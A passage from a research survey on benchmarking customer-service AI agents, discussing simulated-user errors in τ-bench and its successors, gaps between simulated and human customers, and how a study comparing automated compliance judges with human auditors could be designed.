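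Even a perfect grader would give misleading scores if the simulated customer didn't follow its instructions. Several teams have counted such errors in τ-bench and its successors. Barres and colleagues had two annotators review each conversation in τ²-bench, and Sierra did the same for the banking tasks in τ-knowledge. *AURA* (2025) reports a manual check of the original airline tasks, while *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, uses an LLM judge. An error is critical if it can prevent the agent from succeeding or change the result.

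| Test | Conversations with any user error | With a critical error |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, airline (100 conversations) | 47% | 13% |
| τ²-bench, retail (50) | 40% | 12% |
| τ²-bench, telecom (50) | 16% | 6% |
| AURA, τ-bench airline (50) | 22% | Not reported |
| τ-knowledge, banking (194) | Not reported | 2% |
| J-tau, GLM-5.2 as the user | 62.8% | 23.9% |

If every critical error in the τ²-bench airline sample caused a failure, even a perfect agent would have scored only 87%. Barres and colleagues attribute the lower error rate in telecom to the simulated customer's tools, which limit what it can do. J-tau's high error rates may partly reflect false alarms by its judge. *AppWorld-UL* (2026) reports that only 4 of 312 simulated replies were wrong, but a conversation may contain many replies, so the error rate per conversation could be higher.

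*From Conversation to Query Execution* (2025), a test of agents that search medical records, lists the errors that forced its researchers to rerun conversations. In 41.8% of these errors, the simulated user left out necessary details, and in 19.5% it ended the conversation too early. Early endings are a particular problem for compliance tests because the agent may not have reached the step where it had to give a notice. A fair grader would record that step as "not reached" instead of "failed".

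The agent's style also affects how accurately the simulated user follows its own instructions. Teja, Talur and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows*, gave simulated users 500 long sets of instructions, such as trying several train times in order and then booking a taxi. Because the tool results were scripted, they could check whether the user followed the instructions exactly. The same model, playing the user, did so in 62.8% of cases when the assistant named only the task that had succeeded or failed, and in 92.8% when the assistant repeated the details of each attempt. An agent whose SOP tells it to read details back may therefore score higher partly because it reminds the simulated user what to do next.

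Teja and colleagues greatly reduced this effect by making the simulated user record what it had tried, what had happened and what to do next before each message. The model's average over five assistant styles rose from 80.0% to 93.5%, and the standard deviation fell from 12.4 points to 2.0. But the method lowered the success rate of the smallest model (32 billion parameters) from 25.2% to 16.8%.

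A simulated user can follow its brief perfectly and still be unlike real customers. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, had people play the customer in 18 τ-bench retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. On tasks that the agent passed 60% of the time with simulated users, it passed 39.0% of the time with US participants. On tasks it had never passed with simulated users, it passed 30.8% of the time. Part of the second difference is probably regression to the mean, because Seshadri and colleagues chose tasks on which all five simulated runs had failed. The agent also succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%) than with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%), a difference that testing with a single simulated customer would not reveal.

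Human users also cause failures. In *CUEing User Simulators* (2026), agents succeeded in 61% of τ²-bench conversations with human users, and in 75% after the researchers removed failures caused by the user or the test environment. With GPT-5.4 Mini as a simulated user, the figures were 70% and 81%. Reporting both success rates separates the agent's performance from the customer's, even when the customer makes mistakes.

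### What agreement with human auditors would settle

The existing comparisons between automated judges and people are too small to show whether conversational compliance can be graded reliably. CXBench relied on one expert, and the human checks of CompliBench's internal judges covered only 100 items each.

A convincing study would have at least two trained auditors grade the same complete traces independently, without seeing the judge's verdicts. The traces would come from several agents and industries, and nobody would have used them to tune the judge. The auditors would grade each requirement separately and mark it as not applicable if the customer never triggered it. If they disagreed because a requirement had two defensible readings, the researchers would have to clarify it and have the auditors grade it again.

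The study would also have to report more than one agreement figure. Yang and colleagues prefer raw accuracy to Cohen's kappa for checking their internal judges, because a few disagreements can lower kappa sharply when nearly all items have the same label. But if 95 of 100 turns are compliant, a judge that passes every turn is 95% accurate and catches no violations. Detection and false-alarm rates for each requirement would reveal that failure.

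To estimate a false-alarm rate of 5% to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, auditors would need about 1,800 compliant conversations. Estimating a detection rate of 90% to within five percentage points would take about 140 conversations with violations. If only 2% of conversations contain a violation, a random sample would need about 7,000 conversations to include that many. Auditors could reduce the work by grading a larger share of the conversations that the judge flagged than of those it passed, then weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

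A judge would be reliable enough for a given requirement if it agreed with each auditor about as often as the auditors agreed with each other, and if its false-alarm rate were well below the violation rate it had to measure. It should also rank the agents in the same order as the auditors. If auditors agreed on whether an agent gave a notice but judges often got it wrong, the case for program-only scoring would be much stronger. If the auditors couldn't agree on whether the agent showed empathy, a better judge wouldn't help, because there would be no settled answer for it to match.
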